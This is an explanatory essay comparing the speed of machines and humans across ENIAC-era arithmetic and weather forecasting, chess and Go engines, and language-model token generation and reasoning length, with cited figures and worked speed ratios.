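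### ENIAC and the artillery shell

Nine months before Matsuzaki beat Wood, the University of Pennsylvania had dedicated a far faster machine, ENIAC, an electronic computer that Eckert and John Mauchly designed for the US Army. ENIAC could add two ten-digit numbers in 200 microseconds, 50,000 times faster than Eckert's person with a pencil and about 7,500 times faster than Yoshio Kojima.

The Army wanted ENIAC for firing tables, which told soldiers what angle to set a gun at for a given distance. To make one, people had to calculate the paths of many shells in short steps. According to Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second flight. The differential analyser, a mechanical device that solved equations, took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds, half as long as the flight itself. The speed ratio was therefore 80 for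 the analyser and 2,400 for ENIAC. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts the person's time at 12 hours, which would lower the ratios to 48 and 1,440.

These times leave out preparation. Operators had to set ENIAC up for each new kind of problem by changing its cables and switches, which Weik says took weeks, including checking. If setup took 80 working hours, a person with a desk calculator would have finished four trajectories before ENIAC started, and ENIAC would have caught up two minutes later. The delay mattered little for firing tables, because the Army needed so many trajectories of the same kind. But for a calculation needed only once, the person could well have finished first.

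### Forecasting the weather by calculation

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed to forecast the weather from the laws of physics, when forecasters mostly looked for old weather maps that resembled the current one. He divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 kilometres across, with five layers in each. He described the air in each layer with seven numbers: its pressure, temperature, density and water content, and its speed in three directions. Equations give the rate at which each number changes, so a person can calculate their values a few hours later and then repeat the process.

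Richardson worked through an example by hand while he was an ambulance driver in France during the First World War, calculating changes over six hours in two columns over central Europe. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), he wrote that this took "the best part of six weeks". The meteorologist Peter Lynch, in a chapter with the same title, used Richardson's other figures to work out that he must have meant about 960 hours of work, probably spread over two years. That made Richardson 160 times slower than the weather, and he had covered only two of the 3,200 columns needed for the whole globe. He estimated that 64,000 people working together could keep pace with the weather.

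The forecast was also badly wrong. Richardson calculated that the air pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal pressure, but the barometer stayed nearly steady, according to an article in American Scientist. The cause was gravity waves, fast ripples in the atmosphere that have little effect on the weather. Richardson's starting data contained large ones, and he multiplied the rate of change at a single moment by six hours. Lynch compares this to watching the sea rise by a metre a second as a wave passes and predicting that it will be more than 20 kilometres higher in six hours.

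In 1950, a team used ENIAC to make the first four successful computer weather forecasts, for days in early 1949. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, treated the atmosphere as a single layer and used an equation whose solutions have no gravity waves. That equation let them take time steps of one to three hours instead of 15 minutes at most, so a day's forecast needed 8 to 24 steps instead of nearly 100.

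Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. Much of that time was spent printing, sorting and reading punched cards, because ENIAC had so little memory. The four forecasts required about a million multiplications and divisions, or about 250,000 each. By Weik's figures, ENIAC took 2.6 milliseconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers and 25 milliseconds to divide them, so these operations would have taken between 11 minutes and 1 hour 44 minutes per forecast, depending on how many were divisions. Charney and colleagues thought that a better routine could cut the total time per forecast to 12 hours. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes punched cards as a major bottleneck for computer forecasting into the 1950s.

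ENIAC was much faster than people at the calculation, but slower than people at forecasting. According to Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, John von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to repeat ENIAC's work by hand. If he meant working years of 2,000 hours and all four forecasts, ENIAC was about 100 times faster. However, human forecasters worked from charts and experience instead of doing this calculation, and they had to finish well within a day for a next-day forecast to be useful. ENIAC finished its forecast only when the weather it was predicting arrived. The quality of its forecasts was also mixed. When Lynch recreated the four forecasts, a forecast of no change had a smaller typical error in three of them, although ENIAC did better on a measure of how well a forecast predicts the pattern of the weather.

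Two years later the team could make the same prediction in five minutes on von Neumann's new computer at Princeton, 288 times faster than on ENIAC. According to Lynch, evidence soon accumulated that even this simple model could match the accuracy of forecasts made by hand.

Lynch later ran the 1950 method on a laptop, which completed the main calculation in about 30 milliseconds, nearly three million times faster than ENIAC. Lynch and Lynch, in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, ran it on a Nokia 6300 mobile phone in less than a second. These comparisons overstate how much faster the arithmetic became, since ENIAC's 24 hours included all the card handling. They also involve a forecast that nobody needs any more. Charney and colleagues were already planning to use some of their next machine's speed to improve the forecasts, with a grid of twice the density.

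### Why the speedup was so large

People had already worked out every step of these calculations, so engineers could speed them up by building faster parts. According to Weik, ENIAC multiplied much as a person does, using a built-in multiplication table up to 9 times 9 and adding up the partial results. It was faster because its vacuum tubes could do each step in a fraction of a millisecond. The laptop and phone programs also followed the 1950 method exactly, so their speed advantage over ENIAC came from the machines rather than the forecasting method.

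Forecasting is also easy to divide among workers. Richardson imagined a huge theatre where each person calculated one part of the weather for one region and passed results to their neighbours. *Richardson's Forecast* (2022) notes that modern parallel computers split up the work in much the same way. Each time step has to finish before the next can start, but a one-day forecast on ENIAC needed at most 24 steps.

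The gains were smaller wherever a person still had to do part of the work. Even if ENIAC's arithmetic took two of the 24 hours, infinitely fast circuits would have saved only those two hours. This is another example of Amdahl's law, which also explains why an electric calculator with a human operator could lose to an abacus.

### From arithmetic to general reasoning

A scientist who has a year to make a discovery has to find out which steps are worth taking, and the history of arithmetic is little evidence of how fast a machine could do that. For example, a machine that followed Richardson's forecasting procedure a million times faster would still have reached the same absurd answer. In 1948, 26 years after Richardson's book, Charney published equations that left out the troublesome waves.

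Speed can sometimes make up for missing insight, though. According to Lynch's chapter, if Richardson had taken many very short steps, his results would have been noisy but reasonable on average. A fast computer would have let him try this, and perhaps discover by experiment what was wrong.

A better argument for treating arithmetic as a guide to AI is that a language model is itself a fixed procedure, since each forward pass is a known series of multiplications and additions. Faster hardware can therefore speed up a model's reasoning, as it sped up the weather forecast, without anyone understanding how the model reasons. But we can't infer from this how fast a given model is to begin with, only how it can get faster.

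In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Our neurons carry out elaborate computations, he argued, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A machine's thoughts might likewise be so far above the level of its circuits that they couldn't use the circuits' speed directly. For such a machine, the number 2 would be a concept with many associations, which would slow its arithmetic. Its designers could give it a calculator, but then it would add fast only as a person with a calculator does.

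Language models largely fit this pattern. One forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds by Ege Erdil's estimate, and ENIAC could do 100 additions in that time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tests how well AI agents forecast events, includes advice to do calculations in code because mental arithmetic is unreliable. But a model that can add two ten-digit numbers correctly in ten tokens needs 0.2 seconds, which is a thousand times slower than ENIAC but 50 times faster than a person with a pencil, who needs 10 seconds.

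## Chess and Go

People knew how to multiply long before they built machines to do it, but nobody knows a practical way to find the best move in chess, so a program has to search through possible continuations. The longer it searches, the better it plays. A chess machine can therefore play as well as a person but more slowly, or at the same speed but worse.

### How a program turns time into strength

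In 1948 Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for choosing a chess move. No computer could run them yet, so Turing worked through them with pencil and paper. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives his time as more than half an hour a move in one passage and 15 to 20 minutes in another. In 1952 he played a game this way against a colleague and lost after giving away his queen. A modern computer following the same rules takes less than five milliseconds a move, so it is at least 180,000 times faster than Turing. Its moves differed from his in ten places, including the move that lost his queen, probably because he took shortcuts and made mistakes.

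The mathematician Claude Shannon outlined the design that most later chess programs used. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each position at that depth, mainly by which pieces are left and how well placed they are. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The scores are crude, but a deeper search relies on them less because it works through what happens after a capture or a threat.

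Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply, and every extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the typical number of legal moves as 30 to 40. With 35 moves per position, looking 12 plies ahead means examining 3.4 × 10^18 final positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all.

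Programs avoid most of this work through alpha-beta pruning. If the first reply to a move wins the program's queen, the program can skip the other replies, because that one is enough to reject the move. At best, this reduces the number of positions to roughly its square root, a few billion for 12 plies, which Deep Blue could examine in under half a minute. The number still grows exponentially, but each ply multiplies it by about 6 instead of 35. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated that four extra plies increase the number of positions about a thousandfold.

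Players measure strength with the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. In chess, beginners are around 800, grandmasters need 2,500, and the highest rating a person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014.

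Ken Thompson measured how search depth affects playing strength by having versions of the chess program Belle play each other at different depths. According to Regan, each extra ply added about 200 rating points, although later tests found smaller gains beyond seven plies. If each extra ply multiplies the search time by six, doubling the time adds about 0.4 of a ply, or 77 points.

### From an hour a move to a phone

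The chess programs of the 1950s were slow and weak. A program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw at the Rand Corporation took more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, from around 1957, was the first to play complete games and, according to History of Information, could beat an inexperienced player.

Later machines improved largely by searching faster. Deep Thought, which used a special chip to generate moves, beat a grandmaster at tournament pace in 1988. Its successor, Deep Blue, had 480 chess chips and 30 ordinary processors. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Each side had about three minutes a move, so Deep Blue's speed ratio at the standard of a world champion was about 1.

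Ordinary computers soon caught up with Deep Blue. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, went through Deep Blue's games with the program Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match planned for 2001. In a recollection published by Chess Tigers, he said he was shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue had. By 2009 a phone could play at that level.

| Year | Program and hardware | Time per move | Strength |
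|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Turing's rules, pencil and paper | 15 to over 30 minutes | Lost to a colleague |
| 1959 | Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, Johniac | Over an hour | No rating |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, special chip | About 3 minutes | About 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, 480 chess chips | About 3 minutes | Narrowly beat Kasparov (about 2,850) |
| 2006 | Rybka, desktop PC | Tournament pace | 2,902 |
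| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, phone | Tournament pace | About 2,900, judged by its moves |
| 2025 | Stockfish 17.1, slowed-down Raspberry Pi Zero | About 13 seconds | About 2,900 |

### Better software on old machines

Faster hardware explains only part of this progress. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post by hippke, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. When limited in how many positions it could search, Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, reached that level with the computing power of a 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so three years later. hippke concluded that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

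A year later hippke repeated the work with better measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and moved the date to 1997. The PC programs actually available didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the software advantage was still about ten years. The new measurements also showed that extra time helps less as the search gets larger. Halving the search from 17.5 million positions a move to 8.7 million lowered playing strength by only 14 points, but halving it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered it by 335.

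By interpolation, Stockfish 8 plays at a rating of 2,850 when it searches about 83,000 positions per move. Dividing this number by the search speeds in hippke's benchmarks of different processors gives the time Stockfish needs per move on each one. Dividing a champion's three minutes per move by that time gives the speed ratio.

| Processor | Positions per second | Time to match Kasparov's level | Speed ratio |
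|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 83 seconds | 2 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 13 seconds | 13 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 0.65 seconds | 275 |
| AMD 5950X (2021) | 71 million | 1.2 milliseconds | 155,000 |

The last figure assumes that the chip's 16 cores can share a very short search perfectly, which they can't. One core would still be about 10,000 times faster than the champion. By these numbers, hippke's date of 1997 also seems cautious, since it fits a machine that spends only about a second on each move. With three minutes a move, even the 386 would have been stronger than Kasparov, if the program could have fitted into its memory.

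A 2025 test described in Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* points the same way. A player called EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. The opponent, standing in for a top human player, was a much older version of Stockfish on a fast PC, with an estimated rating of 2,850. The Pi was too strong at equal time, so EvilNalu slowed its processor and gave it a thirtieth of its opponent's time. The Pi then scored 36 points out of 100, a performance of about 2,750. With a fifteenth of the time it scored 59.5, or about 2,900. So even on this hardware, Stockfish needed only between a thirtieth and a fifteenth of its opponent's time to play at a champion's level.

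In chess, then, machines were slow partly because their software was poor. With the methods programmers later found, the same computers could have played much faster at the same standard. This may apply less to neural networks. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, and that larger networks might not run on such machines.

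### The dispute over slow chess

Commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disagreed about whether chess machines were ever superhuman but slow. Ege Erdil said they were. In 1997, programs on ordinary PCs were rated only 2,400 to 2,500, but Erdil argued that they could play as well as the best people if they had orders of magnitude more time than their opponents.

Hsu's figures support Erdil. Deep Blue's chips did the work of about 8 trillion ordinary instructions a second. A 300 MHz PC that completed one instruction per cycle and had enough memory would have needed about eight weeks to find the move Deep Blue found in three minutes, and six years to play a 40-move game. A more favourable estimate uses chess programmers' rule of thumb that doubling the time per move adds 70 rating points. A program rated 2,450 needs another 400 points to match Kasparov, so it would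 need about 50 times as long, or two and a half hours a move. At Kasparov's level, a PC in 1997 therefore had a speed ratio between 1/50 and 1/27,000.

Another commenter objected that in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, more time for both sides had historically favoured the person. Programs spread their effort over nearly every line, while a strong player picked out the few lines that mattered and followed them much further. The commenter also doubted that a PC with 16 megabytes of memory could make good use of so much time.

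Apart from the point about memory, both positions can be true. Erdil gives extra time only to the machine, and the objection gives it to both players. Suppose we draw a curve of strength against time for each of them, and every tenfold increase in time adds 300 points for the person but 200 for the machine. With invented numbers, the curves might run like this:

| Time per move | Person's strength | Machine's strength |
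|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| 18 seconds | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 3 minutes | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| 30 minutes | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| 5 hours | 3,500 | 3,200 |

The machine's speed relative to a person's falls as the standard of play rises. The curves cross at 18 seconds a move and a standard of 2,600, where the speed ratio is 1. At lower standards the machine is faster. When both players have more than 18 seconds, the person wins, and the lead grows with the time available. The machine also keeps improving with more time, and with five hours a move it plays as well as a person with 30 minutes, which is a speed ratio of 0.1.

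Results from real games fit curves that cross, with computers ahead in fast games and people ahead in slow ones. Hsu notes that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, but that none did so at tournament pace for another 11 years. In the late 1990s Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat it by 1.5 to 0.5 in slow ones. *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* (Harding, 2003) called the computer "already king" in five-minute games. At tournament pace a grandmaster had a fair chance, and at correspondence pace a skilful person was still stronger. Part of the computer's advantage in fast games had little to do with thinking, since people have to move the pieces by hand and blunder when they are short of time.

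The evidence from correspondence chess is weaker, because its players may use chess programs themselves. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* records that the supercomputer Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5 to 0.5 at tournament pace in 2005. Yet an earlier version had just lost two correspondence games to the grandmaster Arno Nickel. In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Nickel told Lutzenberger that once Hydra had misjudged a quiet position, deeper calculation didn't correct the error. But Nickel had engines to help him, so his wins show only that a person could still add something to a machine's play at correspondence pace.

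Nickel also did badly in another slow match, against six programs with very long thinking times. The programs led 3.5 to 1.5 with one game unfinished. In *Das Fernschach lebt*, Nickel blamed his own unsound attempts to win, but acknowledged that the programs had shown unexpected potential with so much time. Human operators had helped the programs play their best, so this result is also hard to interpret.

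People eventually lost their advantage in slow chess. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes the change from the point of view of a world correspondence champion. Public programs were too weak to matter in 1996, and in 2017 Edwards could still win by finding moves they missed. Since neural networks improved the programs, strong correspondence events have begun to end with every game drawn. Machines took the lead first in five-minute games, then at tournament pace between 1997 and 2006. When players had several days a move, people stopped adding much only around 2020. People may likewise gain more than AI agents from extra hours on research tasks.

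### Years to surpass people in skill and in speed

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, to 2006, when Rybka passed Kasparov's record of 2,851. The end date is fairly solid, but the start date comes from a graph by Hans Moravec that gives no source for the rating. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950.

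*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were better than beginners by 1987. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

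Both periods measure skill at roughly the pace of a human game, so neither shows how long machines took to become fast. For chess, we can roughly convert a difference in speed into years of progress. Machines gained about 2,100 rating points in 49 years, or 43 a year. At 70 points per doubling of thinking time, a machine with 50 times as long to think is about 400 points stronger, which equals about nine years of progress. A machine that needs 50 times as long as a person to play equally well should therefore match that person at equal time about nine years later. This fits the history of the PC, which by the more favourable estimate played at Kasparov's level at 1/50 of his speed in 1997 and passed him at equal time in 2006.

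The speed ratio kept growing after parity. By 2021 an ordinary PC running Stockfish 8 was at least 10,000 times faster than a champion while playing equally well, so its advantage had doubled about every 14 months since 2006. That advantage is still far smaller than the one computers have in arithmetic. An essay on Second Thoughts observes that chess engines can't do a lifetime's work in a second, and even the ratio of 155,000 fits only 43 hours of work into a second.

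The slow stage is harder to date in Go. Erdil thought that programs from before AlphaGo would also have been superhuman with enough time, so he called the general pattern close to a tautology. Another commenter pointed out that the same was true of any computer in 1950, since programmers already knew how to search every line of play, though a move might have taken a googol (10^100) years. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four plies ahead without pruning means examining nearly 4 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Erdil expected the programs of the 2000s to need far less time than an exhaustive search, but did not estimate how much less.

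## Language models reasoning in text

Language models can attempt tasks such as planning an experiment or finding the flaw in a contract, where a chess program's search is no help. They do it by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This makes them the most direct evidence so far on the speed of core reasoning. Companies and testing firms publish how many tokens a second each model writes, but the time a model takes to solve a problem depends just as much on how many tokens it needs, which can be a handful or hundreds of thousands.

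### What limits each token

Each forward pass of a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system has to pick one and add it to the text before it can begin another pass, so the model writes one token per pass. The layers within a pass also have to run in order, since each one uses the output of the layer before.

Every pass uses the model's weights, or parameters. An ordinary AI chip stores them in memory beside the processor and has to move them to the processor again for each token. Cerebras (2026), a company that sells a different kind of chip, describes this movement as the main limit on large models, ahead of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading all of it once takes 24 milliseconds, so a model that filled the memory and used every weight in each pass couldn't write more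 than 42 tokens a second for any one user. That is close to Ege Erdil's estimate of 50, which was based on delays in the multiplications.

A company can spread the weights over several chips so that each chip reads less, but the chips must then usually exchange results at every layer. According to Cerebras, each added chip makes this exchange take longer and leaves less computation to speed up, so adding chips eventually makes the model slower. Simulations of neurons slowed down for the same reason when researchers went from four chips to eight.

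Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. The wafer has 900,000 processor cores with 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside them. It can read 21 petabytes a second, so it can read all its memory in about two microseconds. Other companies rarely use so much of this kind of memory because it takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs far more, according to aicentral in *Cerebras*.

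OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next. The system writes up to 750 tokens a second, or one every 1.33 milliseconds. Reading the weights would take only about 0.2 milliseconds of that, even if the model filled 100 wafers and they were read in turn. The rest is presumably spent working through the layers and passing results between wafers, so the number of layers and the communication between chips matter more once memory is fast enough.

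### Why sharing a chip slows everyone on it

Batching makes each token cheaper because a chip that has fetched some weights can use them for many users' text before fetching the next ones. But the chip also has to read each conversation's stored context.

Suppose a model's weights take up 40 gigabytes of an H100's memory and each conversation takes up one. With one user, the chip reads 41 gigabytes per token and can write 82 tokens a second. With 40 users, it reads 80 gigabytes to write one token for each of them. Each user then gets 42 tokens a second, about half as many, but the chip writes 1,675 in total, about 20 times as many. With enough users, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the memory, and each user's text slows further.

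AI companies now let users pay to avoid this queue. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that runs Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models of late 2026, up to 2.5 times faster without changing the model. It costs $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* explains that the same option for another Anthropic model devotes more computing power to each request. If Anthropic earns the same amount per chip in both modes, a chip in fast mode produces about half as much text in total. Fast mode speeds up the writing but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token.

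### How fast models and people write

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ranking in *Comparison of Models*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Slightly older versions of both indicate typical speeds at this level. GPT-6 Astra writes 45 to 49 tokens a second (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*), and Claude Fable 5.1 writes 62 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*).

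Fast modes and special hardware raise these speeds considerably. mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, puts the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* reports that GPT-6 Astra also has an Ultrafast mode, which runs on Nvidia's ordinary AI chips and is up to eight times faster than standard. Its top speed would be about 370 tokens a second.

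Smaller models are faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) presented a smaller version of a programming model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. A chip from the startup Taalas holds the record. Its circuits have the weights of one model built in, Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas says the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user.

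People produce and read text much more slowly than language models do. Four tokens make about three English words, so ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, is 3.3 tokens a second. Silent reading, at about 240 words a minute, is 5.3 tokens a second, and the typing benchmark in *Counting AGIs* is 1.2.

Inner speech is harder to time, because people abbreviate when they talk to themselves. In a study published in 1990, Rodney Korba had people solve short verbal problems silently and then spell out in full sentences what had gone through their minds. Their full sentences were equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, or 89 tokens a second. Nobody can check that the sentences matched the original thoughts, and people may have added words. But if the estimate is roughly right, today's leading models at their standard speeds write no faster than a person thinks in words.

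| Writer, speaker or reader | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 1.2 |
| Person speaking | 3.3 |
| Person reading silently | 5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 |
| Person's inner speech, spelled out in full | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast mode | Up to about 370 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | Up to 750 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 |
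| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | Almost 17,000 |

Another way to compare people with machines is by how much information they produce per second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in around a billion. A skilled typist, for instance, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and each character carries about one bit because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. By the same accounting, a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second, 19 times as much as the typist. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, uses a higher figure of 60 bits a second for people talking or reading, which would make the model about three times as fast.

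Neither figure measures how much thinking happens before the words come out. Lawrence compared the brain to a racing engine on bicycle tyres because it can compute much faster than it can communicate. By his rough estimate, simulating a brain would take more than 10^18 operations a second, while a person can communicate at most about 100 bits a second.

### Writing faster and finishing later

Suppose a person solves a problem in five minutes, and a model needs 20,000 reasoning tokens to solve it equally well. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes 15 times faster than the person can speak, but it takes 400 seconds, which is 100 seconds longer than the person. At 1,500 tokens a second, it takes about 13 seconds.

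The speed ratio is the person's time in seconds, multiplied by the model's tokens per second and divided by the tokens it needs. For the five-minute problem, it comes out as follows:

| Tokens the model needs | At 50 tokens a second | At 150 | At 750 | At 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 45 | 225 | 450 |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 11 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The number of tokens varies more than the speed does. Twenty thousand tokens are about 15,000 words, while a person talking for five minutes says 750. Models often need so much text because they try approaches that fail, repeat themselves and check results several times. People do some of this too, but much of their thinking never becomes words, so a person who says 750 words may be doing far more thinking than they say aloud.

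The same problem arises when comparing two models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two had equal scores on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of knowledge, science, programming and office work. Fable 5.1 writes about 40% faster, but according to the firm's pages on the two models, it used 110 million tokens to complete the index, while GPT-6 Astra used 54 million. If both totals come from the same version of the tests, Astra would need about two-thirds of the time that Fable needs.

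Faster writing also leaves some delays unchanged. Cerebras compared the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on matched professional tasks and found that the Ultrafast version finished them 5.6 times as fast. On difficult academic questions, where the model spends most of its time writing, it was 6.9 times as fast. Both gains are about half the advertised 14-fold increase in token speed. If tokens did arrive 14 times as fast, other delays, such as waiting for other software, took up about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks. The service may also often run below its top speed.

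Few studies time people and language models on the same task, but *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* includes estimates for one. The task is to rate behaviour in home videos, which helps another program predict whether a child is autistic. A person needs 5 to 10 minutes per video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 61 seconds, including reasoning time, which makes it about 5 to 10 times as fast if its ratings were as good as a person's. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash took 15 seconds, or 20 to 40 times as fast, but its accuracy was 80%, compared with 89.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

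### Why better answers take longer

Gemini's results are typical because two common ways to get better answers from a language model, using a larger model and letting it reason for longer, both take time. A larger model has more weights to read for each token, and often more layers to compute. Longer reasoning lets the model break a problem into smaller steps and catch mistakes, but it has to generate more tokens.

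Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* reports that Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku writes 109 tokens a second and scores 17 on the Intelligence Index, while Fable 5.1 writes 65 tokens a second and scores 53. Not all of the difference comes from size, since Fable 5.1 is also about a year newer.

GPT-6 Astra shows the effect of longer reasoning more clearly, because users can choose how much effort the same model puts into an answer. Artificial Analysis tested all five settings:

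| Effort | Score | Total tokens (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

The model writes at nearly the same speed on every setting, so almost all the extra time comes from writing more text. The returns diminish quickly. Going from low to medium effort roughly doubles the time and adds nine points, but going from high to maximum more than doubles it again and adds only two. Chess programs also gain less from each doubling of their search as the search gets larger.

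This affects the slow stage between a machine's first success at a task and parity. When a task is at the limit of what a model can do, only the slowest setting may succeed, so the speed ratio will be low. In these tests, a score of 57 took 19 minutes per task, compared with less than seven for a score of 52. A later model that reached 57 on medium effort would do the same work in a fraction of the time, even if it wrote no faster.

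Better hardware can give a user the same quality sooner. According to Cerebras, the Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version. A user could also use the time saved for longer reasoning. At eight times its standard speed, GPT-6 Astra could write everything it needs for an average task at maximum effort in about 2.4 minutes, less than the low setting takes at standard speed.

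### Problems that are slow for both

If the length of a model's reasoning were unrelated to how hard a problem is for people, the speed ratio would vary unpredictably from one problem to the next. The best-known evidence on this is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). De Varda and colleagues gave people and language models the same problems, ranging from sums to puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid turns into another. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens.

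The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the results for DeepSeek-R1 on the seven kinds of problem in the published version. Within one kind, the correlation between tokens and human time averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. That accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Between the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

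The study is about relative difficulty, so it doesn't show how many seconds a model needs. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, de Varda left out processing time because it depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort. Suppose three problems take a person 10, 30 and 90 seconds and take a model 500, 1,500 and 4,500 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the model is as fast as the person on all three. At 750 it is 15 times faster, and at 5 it is ten times slower, but the correlation between the person's times and the model's token counts is perfect in every case.

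A high correlation between a model's token counts and people's solving times doesn't guarantee that the speed ratio stays the same as problems get longer. Suppose three problems take a person 10, 30 and 90 seconds and take a model 500, 4,500 and 40,500 tokens. The logarithms of tokens and time, which researchers often use for such data, correlate perfectly. But at 50 tokens a second the model takes 10, 90 and 810 seconds, so it matches the person on the shortest problem and is nine times slower on the longest. Estimating how long a model would take to do a scientist's year of work requires knowing how the ratio changes with length, and short puzzles can't show that.

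Several researchers also doubt that token counts measure effort at all. Hu and Wang describe an experiment by Vankov and colleagues, who changed the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages about sums as easy as 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of the text may be a pattern learned in training. Another critic argued that the same tasks can be hard for two systems that work in different ways.

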